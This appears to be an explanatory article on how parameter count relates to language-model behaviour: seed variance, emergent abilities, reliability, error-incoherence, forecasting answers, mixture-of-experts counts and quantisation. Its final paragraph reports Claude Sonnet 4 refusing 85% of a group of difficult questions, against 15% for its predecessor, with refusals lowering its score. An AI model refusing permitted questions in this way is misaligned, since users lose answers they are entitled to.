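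The chance that a run succeeds doesn't always rise with size either. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models while keeping them at four layers, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again. Average accuracy dropped because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. This can also produce U-shaped scaling, as can the competing skills described in the previous section.

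### The size at which one run is hardest to predict

Suppose that a small model learns a skill with 20% of random seeds, a medium one with 50% and a large one with 95%. If each run scores 1 when the model learns the skill and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the score is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed.

| Model | Share of seeds that succeed | Variance | Chance that the best guess about one run is wrong |
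|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.16 | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Large | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

A forecaster who knows these shares exactly will predict a run of the medium model correctly 50% of the time at best, but a run of the large model 95% of the time. In this example, adding parameters first makes a single run harder to predict and then much easier.

Suppose a researcher trains one model of each size. There is a 76% chance that the results will show a single jump from failure to success. The jump is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one, so two laboratories could report different thresholds for the same skill. In another 12.5% of cases, the skill would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one. It takes many runs of each size to see the gradual trend. Even with 25 runs of the medium model, the measured share of successful runs would typically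 be off by about 10 percentage points.

### Splits in language tasks

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the main comparisons, they did this 80 times per mixture.

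When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer with one of the four letters. With a 10% mixture, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The larger model needed fewer examples, and all 80 of its runs were already in that range with the 10% mixture. The smaller model's runs also split in their loss on MMLU answers, but their ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. Runs with similar training loss, which is what scaling laws predict, can therefore differ in what they can do.

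This experiment is a limited substitute for repeated pretraining. All runs of a given model started with the same weights below the final layer, taken from a model that had already learned to answer such questions, so they show how reliably it relearns a skill. Much of what it relearned was the answer format. The larger model also went through its data five times and the smaller one twice, so they differed in more than size.

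Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simpler language task, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the wrong one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on such sentences. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently. In this setting, the extra layers improved the typical result but made the result of a single run harder to predict.

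### How an ability arrives during training

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, while *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears during a run and what changes in the network at that moment. The study uses saved versions (checkpoints) of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, again with ten seeds per size. In the main task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number.

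Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The seeds that learned it did so at different points in training, on average earlier in larger models. The probability of the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The "all ten" result comes from a single test string. In a follow-up with several strings, only seven of the 410-million-parameter models are listed as copying every string correctly. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out luck, since a true success rate of 75% would produce ten successes about 6% of the time.

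The sudden rise coincided with a change in attention patterns. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it, which determine how much information the head takes from each. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated on the previous token and another on the place in the first string to copy from. The two heads can solve the task together, but neither is enough alone. If the second string breaks off after an 8, the network can find the 9 that followed the earlier 8 and output another 9.

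To check that these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues recorded the later checkpoint's attention weights on the test string. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same string, replacing only the attention weights of chosen heads with the recorded ones. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides the attention patterns. The same was true of three other tasks, including the one in which a model supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence.

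The two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment makes the ability appear slightly earlier in training but doesn't show that the patterns would have worked much earlier. The researchers also picked the heads that raised the right answer's probability most on that same string. Across different strings, the sets of important heads overlapped about five times as much as random sets would, though far from completely.

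Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models find the patterns sooner because they have more heads, each with an independent chance of finding a useful pattern. If each head had a 5% chance in a given stretch of training, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The share of runs that find the pattern would then rise smoothly with the number of heads, even though each run either finds it or doesn't.

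Their experiments on artificial data partly support this. One task required a transformer to combine a few specific digits from a longer string, and adding heads consistently lowered the loss. When the researchers kept the width at 128 and divided it among 128 heads, a single-layer model still learned the task quickly. Dividing the width this way leaves the parameter count essentially unchanged. Adding layers, which raises the count, gave no real benefit, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps. In a second task, based on cellular automata like Rule 110, extra layers helped and very small heads slowed learning. So the chance that a run learns a skill depends on where the added parameters go and on what the skill requires.

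### Agreement on individual answers

To find out how often runs of the same size gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

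*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that runs gave to every possible next token, using five Pythia seeds at each of the same five sizes. Early in training the runs became more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. Between about 250 and 2,000 steps they became less alike, although every run's loss was still falling. They began to use context during this period, evidently in different ways. After that they slowly became more alike again.

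In this last phase, runs of larger models converged faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started, when their predictions were close to uniform guesses. On average, more parameters made a run's outcome less dependent on its seed, as Vyas and colleagues also found for wider networks. But runs agreed well only on frequent words such as "the". They agreed much less on nouns and verbs, and on rare tokens they finished further apart than they began.

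### Repeated runs of larger models

Repeating training runs is so expensive that nearly all of this research is limited to small models. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training the whole model family with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars, and the developers trained one model of each size instead. *ReScraper* (2026) measures variation between seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. For that model, variation between seeds didn't obscure the difference between two versions of a web text collection, since the worst of five runs on one version scored higher than the best of five on the other.

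As a substitute for training with several seeds, *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends measuring how much a score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of one run, because this requires no extra training. This can show how noisy a test is, but not whether some seeds succeed and others fail, because a failing run may score the same at every checkpoint.

The largest models covered here with repeated training runs from scratch are the ten that Madaan and colleagues trained, each using about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thirty-fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply above a billion parameters or to abilities more sophisticated than copying and completing patterns. If they do, the largest models should reliably learn skills that smaller models learn only in some runs, and the seed should matter most for skills that the largest models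 are barely able to learn. Testing this would require repeating a frontier training run several times, which developers rarely do.

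## Predicting how a given model will answer

Someone using a language model wants to know how that model will answer a particular question, regardless of how a model trained with a different seed would answer it. If the question has one right answer, anyone who can work it out can predict the model's answer by predicting that the model will be right. Predicting that the model will be wrong is less useful, because there are usually many possible wrong answers.

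A forecaster who knows only a model's average accuracy can always predict the more common result. This works well for a model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, but badly for one that succeeds about half the time. Individual results can therefore become harder to predict as models grow and then easier again, as with skills that models learn only with some random seeds. To do better, the forecaster has to know which questions the model will fail on.

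### Errors on questions that look easy

People usually expect models to fail on hard questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this expectation holds for 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM from the BigScience research collaboration. The published sizes range from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. Some models were only pretrained, and others were trained further to follow instructions or suit human preferences. All are old by 2026 standards, and none used long written-out reasoning.

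| Domain | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's ratings |
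| Transformations | Reformat or extract information, such as the domain of an email address | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

The researchers worded every question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also surveyed people and converted each measure of difficulty into the percentage of people expected to fail. For example, 18% of people were expected to fail to unscramble "efe", 50% "ngiotuq" (quoting) and 97% "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements).

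A model matches human difficulty perfectly if it answers every question correctly up to some difficulty level and none beyond it. Anyone who could judge a question's difficulty could then predict the result. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high except for BLOOM on addition. But larger models still failed on some of the easiest questions, except for GPT-4 on science, which made almost no errors up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level in any domain, after a correction for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Models with the further training matched human difficulty less well than raw models.

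Zhou and his co-authors also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, in which the model declines to answer or produces text that isn't an answer. Raw models often avoided the question, while the later GPT models almost always gave a plausible answer, right or wrong. Among raw models, the shares of right and wrong answers both rose with training compute. The four raw GPT-3 models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so their differences in compute come from parameter count.

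A rise in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean users should trust a model's answers less. Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and avoids answering 60%, while a large one answers 60% correctly, answers 35% wrongly and avoids 5%. The large model gives more wrong answers, and 88% of its failures are wrong answers rather than avoidance, compared with 25% of the small model's. But only 37% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 50% of the small model's.

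The danger is that people don't notice the errors. In a second survey, participants who judged whether a model's answers were correct rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. The researchers found very few other areas where people could safely supervise a model.

*Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study, adds that the researchers found the same problems in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. It gives no figures for either model.

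### Sensitivity to wording

Larger models did better on the study's third measure, stability under rewording. Zhou and colleagues define it as

stability = ½ × (chance that a right answer stays right + chance that a failure stays a failure)

when another of the 15 wordings is picked at random. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Consider two models that are both right 60% of the time. One gets 60% of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, so both chances are 1 and its stability is 100. The other gets every question right in 9 of the 15 wordings. Its chances are 0.6 and 0.4, which average one half, so its stability is 0. Someone who has seen the first model answer a question once can predict its success on all the other wordings, but a single answer from the second model is no help.

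Stability improved with size and with the further training, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. The raw GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters was still highly sensitive to wording, even on addition problems. Stability is closely related to predictability, so by this measure the larger models were more predictable, despite the paper's title.

Other tests don't show such a steady improvement. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that slight changes in wording or sentence structure could change performance considerably, including in relatively large models trained to follow instructions. A wording that worked well for one model or dataset didn't reliably work for another. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), two of the three most stable models on one group of causal reasoning questions were GPT-3 models with 0.35 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.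 GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were the least stable on the mathematical versions. However, a model can also be stable because it fails at a task in every wording.

Newer models still have the problem to very different degrees. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy with a stricter score based on ten slightly different versions of an instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to a small change. The comparison can't show that size made the difference, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's parameter count and the two models differ in much besides size. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites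 a study by Romanou and others from the same year in which rewordings that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by up to 12%.

### Consistent and scattered errors

A model can also give different answers to the same text, because programs usually sample each token from the model's probabilities. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve models on a medical assessment task, ran each model three times. Several models were flawless on one run and failed outright on another, so the flawless run alone would have ranked them among the best.

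Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether more capable models would fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently, like a "hot mess". They collected at least 30 answers to every question from the same trained model. On multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

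error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. The error below is the Brier score, with each answer treated as a probability of 1 for the chosen option. The researchers used a logarithmic measure for their main results but found similar patterns with the Brier score.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance of guessing the next answer |
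|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 90% |

The first two models are always wrong and have the same total error. The first always gives the same wrong answer, so none of its error is variance. The second varies its answers but never gives A, so even its average answer is far from right and its error-incoherence is only 0.33.

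The third model's error is a tenth of the second's and its variance is less than a third as large, yet its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is almost three times as high. The share rises because bias has fallen even more than variance. The third model is much easier to predict than the second, so error-incoherence describes a model's failures and doesn't measure how unpredictable its answers are overall.

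### Error-incoherence and model size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They grouped the questions by how much reasoning the largest model wrote before answering, using this as a measure of difficulty because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. The larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions.

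On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. If a tenfold increase in size cuts bias² to a quarter and variance to a half, and the two start out equal, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 80%, even though variance has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

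On the hardest MMLU questions, error incoherence also rose with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family.

The researchers found a clearer effect of size in an artificial task. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The training data contained up to 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, with the numbers written as digits. Each trained model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the target, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose.

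The variance in this result came from differences between the end points of different paths. The models always chose the most probable digit in this test, so a repeated run from the same starting point would follow the same path. The result therefore doesn't mean that the larger models were harder to predict. They also stayed close to the correct path for longer, which makes their behaviour easier to predict for anyone who knows that path.

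Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when their reasoning was equally long. The pattern also appeared in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including on programming tasks, where the researchers measured length in actions as well as words.

Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. With n independent attempts, the expected error becomes

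bias² + variance / n

Averaging ten answers reduces the error of the third model in the table from 0.20 to 0.03, but the second model's only from 2.00 to 1.40. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect on GPQA with OpenAI's o4-mini, collecting 320 answers per question and averaging up to 32 at a time. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. The average of many answers is easier to predict than a single answer, but someone who lets a model take actions often can't undo them and try again.

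### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post that appeared soon after the paper, objects to the paper's use of the term "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent system is confused or works against itself. By the paper's definition, a model that makes only a few scattered mistakes counts as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited.

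The post also argues that the paper's summary emphasised the wrong results, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. The post dismisses the rising trends for Qwen3 as noise. It accepts the artificial task as an exception but denies that the result is relevant to the paper's larger claim that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of wrong goals. It argues that the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had learned a different goal. Another commenter replied that the task was still evidence, though of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target before they can pursue it reliably.

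The paper's team agreed with some of the criticism. They accepted that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", but a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. That fairly summarizes the evidence, which gives little support to the idea that adding parameters generally makes failures more erratic.

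Another objection is that difficulty could explain why long reasoning and scattered errors go together, since models reason for longer on harder questions. To address this, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

That comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the scatter. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for any of them. If so, answers reached by longer reasoning would vary more with any model, because of how the question is built.

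Errors can also be consistent across models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families chose the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. The models answered nearly all the other questions correctly, and most of their errors were on questions that required probability calculations or involved changing scientific knowledge. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which larger models made more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had developed them. When errors are shared in this way, a forecaster can use one model's mistakes to predict some of another's.

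### What people infer from a few answers

Most users try a model on a few questions and form an impression of what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these impressions with questions from 79 tasks, including those in MMLU. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

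Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't lead people to change their expectations, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to do so. They collected 18,972 responses and used them to train models to predict when people would change their minds. BERT, a language model from 2018, did this better than the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. People's expectations therefore follow regular patterns, even if a model's abilities don't match those expectations.

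To test whether language models match people's expectations, the researchers used these predictions to estimate which questions people would give to various models after a short interaction. Larger models matched expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models.

An example from the paper helps to explain the reversal. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user sees both do arithmetic, correctly concludes that the first can do only that, and wrongly assumes that the second can do all mathematics. Suppose the user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and the second model all thirty. The first answers all ten correctly,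 and the second answers twenty correctly. If a right answer adds 1 point and a mistake subtracts half a point, the second model is better, by 15 points to 10. If a mistake subtracts 5 points, the second model scores −30 and the first still scores 10.

The second model can do everything the first can, so the loss comes entirely from the user's wrong prediction. This supports the claim that larger models can be harder for people to predict, at least after a short interaction and with models from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't show that larger models' successes are inherently unpredictable, because someone who had tested the second model on single-variable calculus would have known not to use it for that.

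### Forecasting success on single questions

A test with the right range of questions can replace the user's impression. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test to address the problem that an average score gives little information about individual questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Predicting success on every question would be right 79.8% of the time, but it wouldn't identify the questions that the model gets wrong, even if some were very easy and others very hard.

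The method rates each question on 18 scales. Each scale measures how much the question demands of one kind of ability or knowledge, or how much some other feature adds to its difficulty. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Other scales cover areas of knowledge, how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. Ten simple additions scored as a single question require no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they give the model more chances to make a mistake. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

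The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Running another model on these questions shows how its success declines as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities on the same scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is expected to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only reached level 2. Unlike a single measure of difficulty, the profile can explain why a model solves a hard logic problem but fails a question most people find easy.

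For more accurate forecasts, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a model would answer correctly. In tests on 15 language models, it outperformed predictors based on numerical representations of the question's text and predictors made by fine-tuning a language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and tests that hadn't been used to build it, where such forecasts usually fail.

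In the profiles, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did better on the scales for logic, mathematics, learning and understanding other people. If two models have the same number of parameters but only one has been trained to reason at length, they will probably score similarly on obscure facts, but the reasoning model will probably do better on logic problems.

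Comparing the accuracy of such forecasts across model sizes can be misleading, because larger models usually succeed more often. For a model with 50% accuracy, a predictor that is right 80% of the time is useful, since always making the same guess would be right only half the time. But if the model has 95% accuracy, a predictor can be right 95% of the time by always predicting success. A better measure is how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure for a model of any size.

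The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and a model with a trillion parameters needs no more test questions than one with a billion. But it predicts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give. Its accuracy also depends on whether the ratings capture what makes the model fail. Two wordings of a question with the same ratings get the same forecast, so one forecast will be wrong if the model answers only one wording correctly.

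## What parameter count leaves out, and its use in law

Two models with the same parameter count can differ in how often they use each parameter, how precisely they store it, and what value training has given it. For some recent designs, it isn't clear which count to use.

### Total and active parameters

Mistral Large 4, a model whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has two parameter counts that differ about twentyfold. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active parameters, the ones the model uses for any one token. In *Large 4*, Gerke gave an active count of about 49 billion for the preview version from earlier that month.

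The gap comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward part of each layer. A mixture of experts divides that part into many smaller networks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has 128 experts, of which four are active at each step, plus one shared expert that is always active. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four experts from 128.

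The two counts show roughly where the parameters are. Let E be the number in the 128 experts, assumed to be of equal size, and S the number that every token uses. In billions,

S + E = 1,050

S + (4/128) × E = 52

which gives E ≈ 1,030 and S ≈ 20. About 98% of the parameters are therefore in experts that most tokens bypass.

Which count is better depends on the purpose. A computer that runs the model needs memory for all 1.05 trillion parameters, because the next token may go to any expert. But the computation per token depends on the active count, so it is about the same as for an ordinary model with 52 billion parameters. The active count is also the N to use in the formula for training compute, C = 6ND.

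Total parameters predict a model's stored knowledge better than active parameters do. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on obscure facts, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models of known size, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Across 93 open models of all designs, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponded to a score about 16 percentage points higher. At that rate, the expected score for Mistral Large 4 would differ by about 21 points depending on whether a forecaster used total or active parameters.

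### Running the same parameters many times

A network can also use each parameter many times for a single answer. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network that solves puzzles by running repeatedly. It keeps the question, its current answer and a list of numbers that serves as working notes. In the Sudoku version, each cycle runs the network six times to update the notes and once to update the answer. Each improvement step has three cycles, and the model takes up to 16 steps.

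That makes 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 runs, or 672 layers of processing. If each run had its own weights, the network would need about 1.7 billion parameters instead of 5 million.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained several versions on 1,000 difficult Sudokus and tested them on 423,000 others. The table includes TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

| Version | Parameters | Layers of processing per improvement step | Accuracy |
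|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| HRM | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |

Cutting the repetitions lowered accuracy by almost 14 points without changing the parameter count. Both versions with twice as many parameters did worse than the standard one, perhaps because a larger network overfits more easily with only 1,000 examples.

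TRM became known for its results on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A version with 7 million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It beat several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the work as the competition's first-place paper. HRM had already reached 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, which *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes as a challenge to the belief that reasoning requires massive scale. Large models have since far surpassed these scores.

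The result is narrow because TRM doesn't process ordinary language and depends on a label that identifies each puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public version of the model on 400 puzzles. It solved 40% with the correct labels, but none when they replaced each label with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged. They suggest that the label may retrieve a stored procedure for each puzzle. It is therefore unclear how the model could handle a new puzzle without a label prepared in advance.

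The 40% score also relied on a vote among the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as ones with the colours swapped. The model scored 29.25% with one attempt at the original puzzle. Repetition within the network contributed little in this test, raising accuracy from 38.25% after the first recursion step to 40.50% at the end.

Even the figure of 7 million leaves out some parameters. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) gives the size as 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings", the lists of numbers that represent the labels. If each list had 512 numbers, the lists for about 14,000 labels would contain as many parameters as the network itself.

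### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers often round a trained model's weights to save memory, which leaves the parameter count unchanged but may alter the learned function. The neuron in the cheese festival example has a threshold of 5 and weights of 6 for good weather, 2 for a partner and 2 for nearby transport. Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 2 changes nothing. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 3 gives 6, 3 and 3, so a partner and nearby transport now add up to 6 and the neuron outputs "go" even in bad weather.

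Mistral Large 4 would take up about 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives the sizes of several compressed versions:

| Version | File size | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | about 610 GB | 4.6 |
| 2-bit | 302 to 378 GB | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 |

The averages, calculated here from the file sizes, are higher than the bit counts in the files' names, probably because the files keep some weights at higher precision and store extra numbers used to undo the rounding. Lautier found no public measurement of how much the smallest files lose. Morris and colleagues found that small language models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. If Mistral Large 4 had stored information at that rate, the 1-bit file could hold only about half of that information.

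### How quickly smaller models catch up

The number of parameters needed for a given test score has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with capability density:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to reach the same score. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

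To find the effective number, they trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula for the loss on the test answers. They then used larger models to relate that loss to test scores. They applied the method to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3.

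The record density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months (Tsinghua University, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). At that rate, after a year the best models would need about one eleventh as many parameters to get the same score.

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training text. More text alone can produce a high density. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens as for one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would be about 2.9 without any improvement in design or data quality, and training it would take about five times as much compute as training the larger one. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some models'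 scores may be too high because test questions were in their training data.

Newer results suggest that small models are catching up at reasoning but not at storing facts. Li combined test scores with release dates to estimate how much scores rose each month among open models of the same size:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
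| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |

The last row covers models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points, so the true gain may be zero. If density for facts had doubled every 3.5 months, the gain would have been about 1.3 points. A reasoning method can solve many problems, but someone who doesn't know when a particular bridge opened can't deduce the year.

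Li's choice of questions may exaggerate the link between size and knowledge. To sort the questions by difficulty, he tested them on six models of increasing capability and discarded any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. SimpleQA's questions weren't selected this way and show the same flat trend, but only for ten models.

### Differences between models of the same size

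Training data determine which facts a model has a chance to store. For 78 of Li's questions, the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Li thinks the decisive factor is how often the training text states the fact. Among the most widely covered subjects, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Texts about a famous bridge usually name it, but few mention the year it opened.

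Further training can change a model's abilities without adding parameters. After previewing Mistral Large 4, Mistral trained it for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to Lautier, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%.

Later training can also make a model decline to answer. On one group of difficult questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the time, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li thinks refusals explain most of this drop. However, Anthropic hasn't published either model's parameter count, so a difference in size can't be ruled out.

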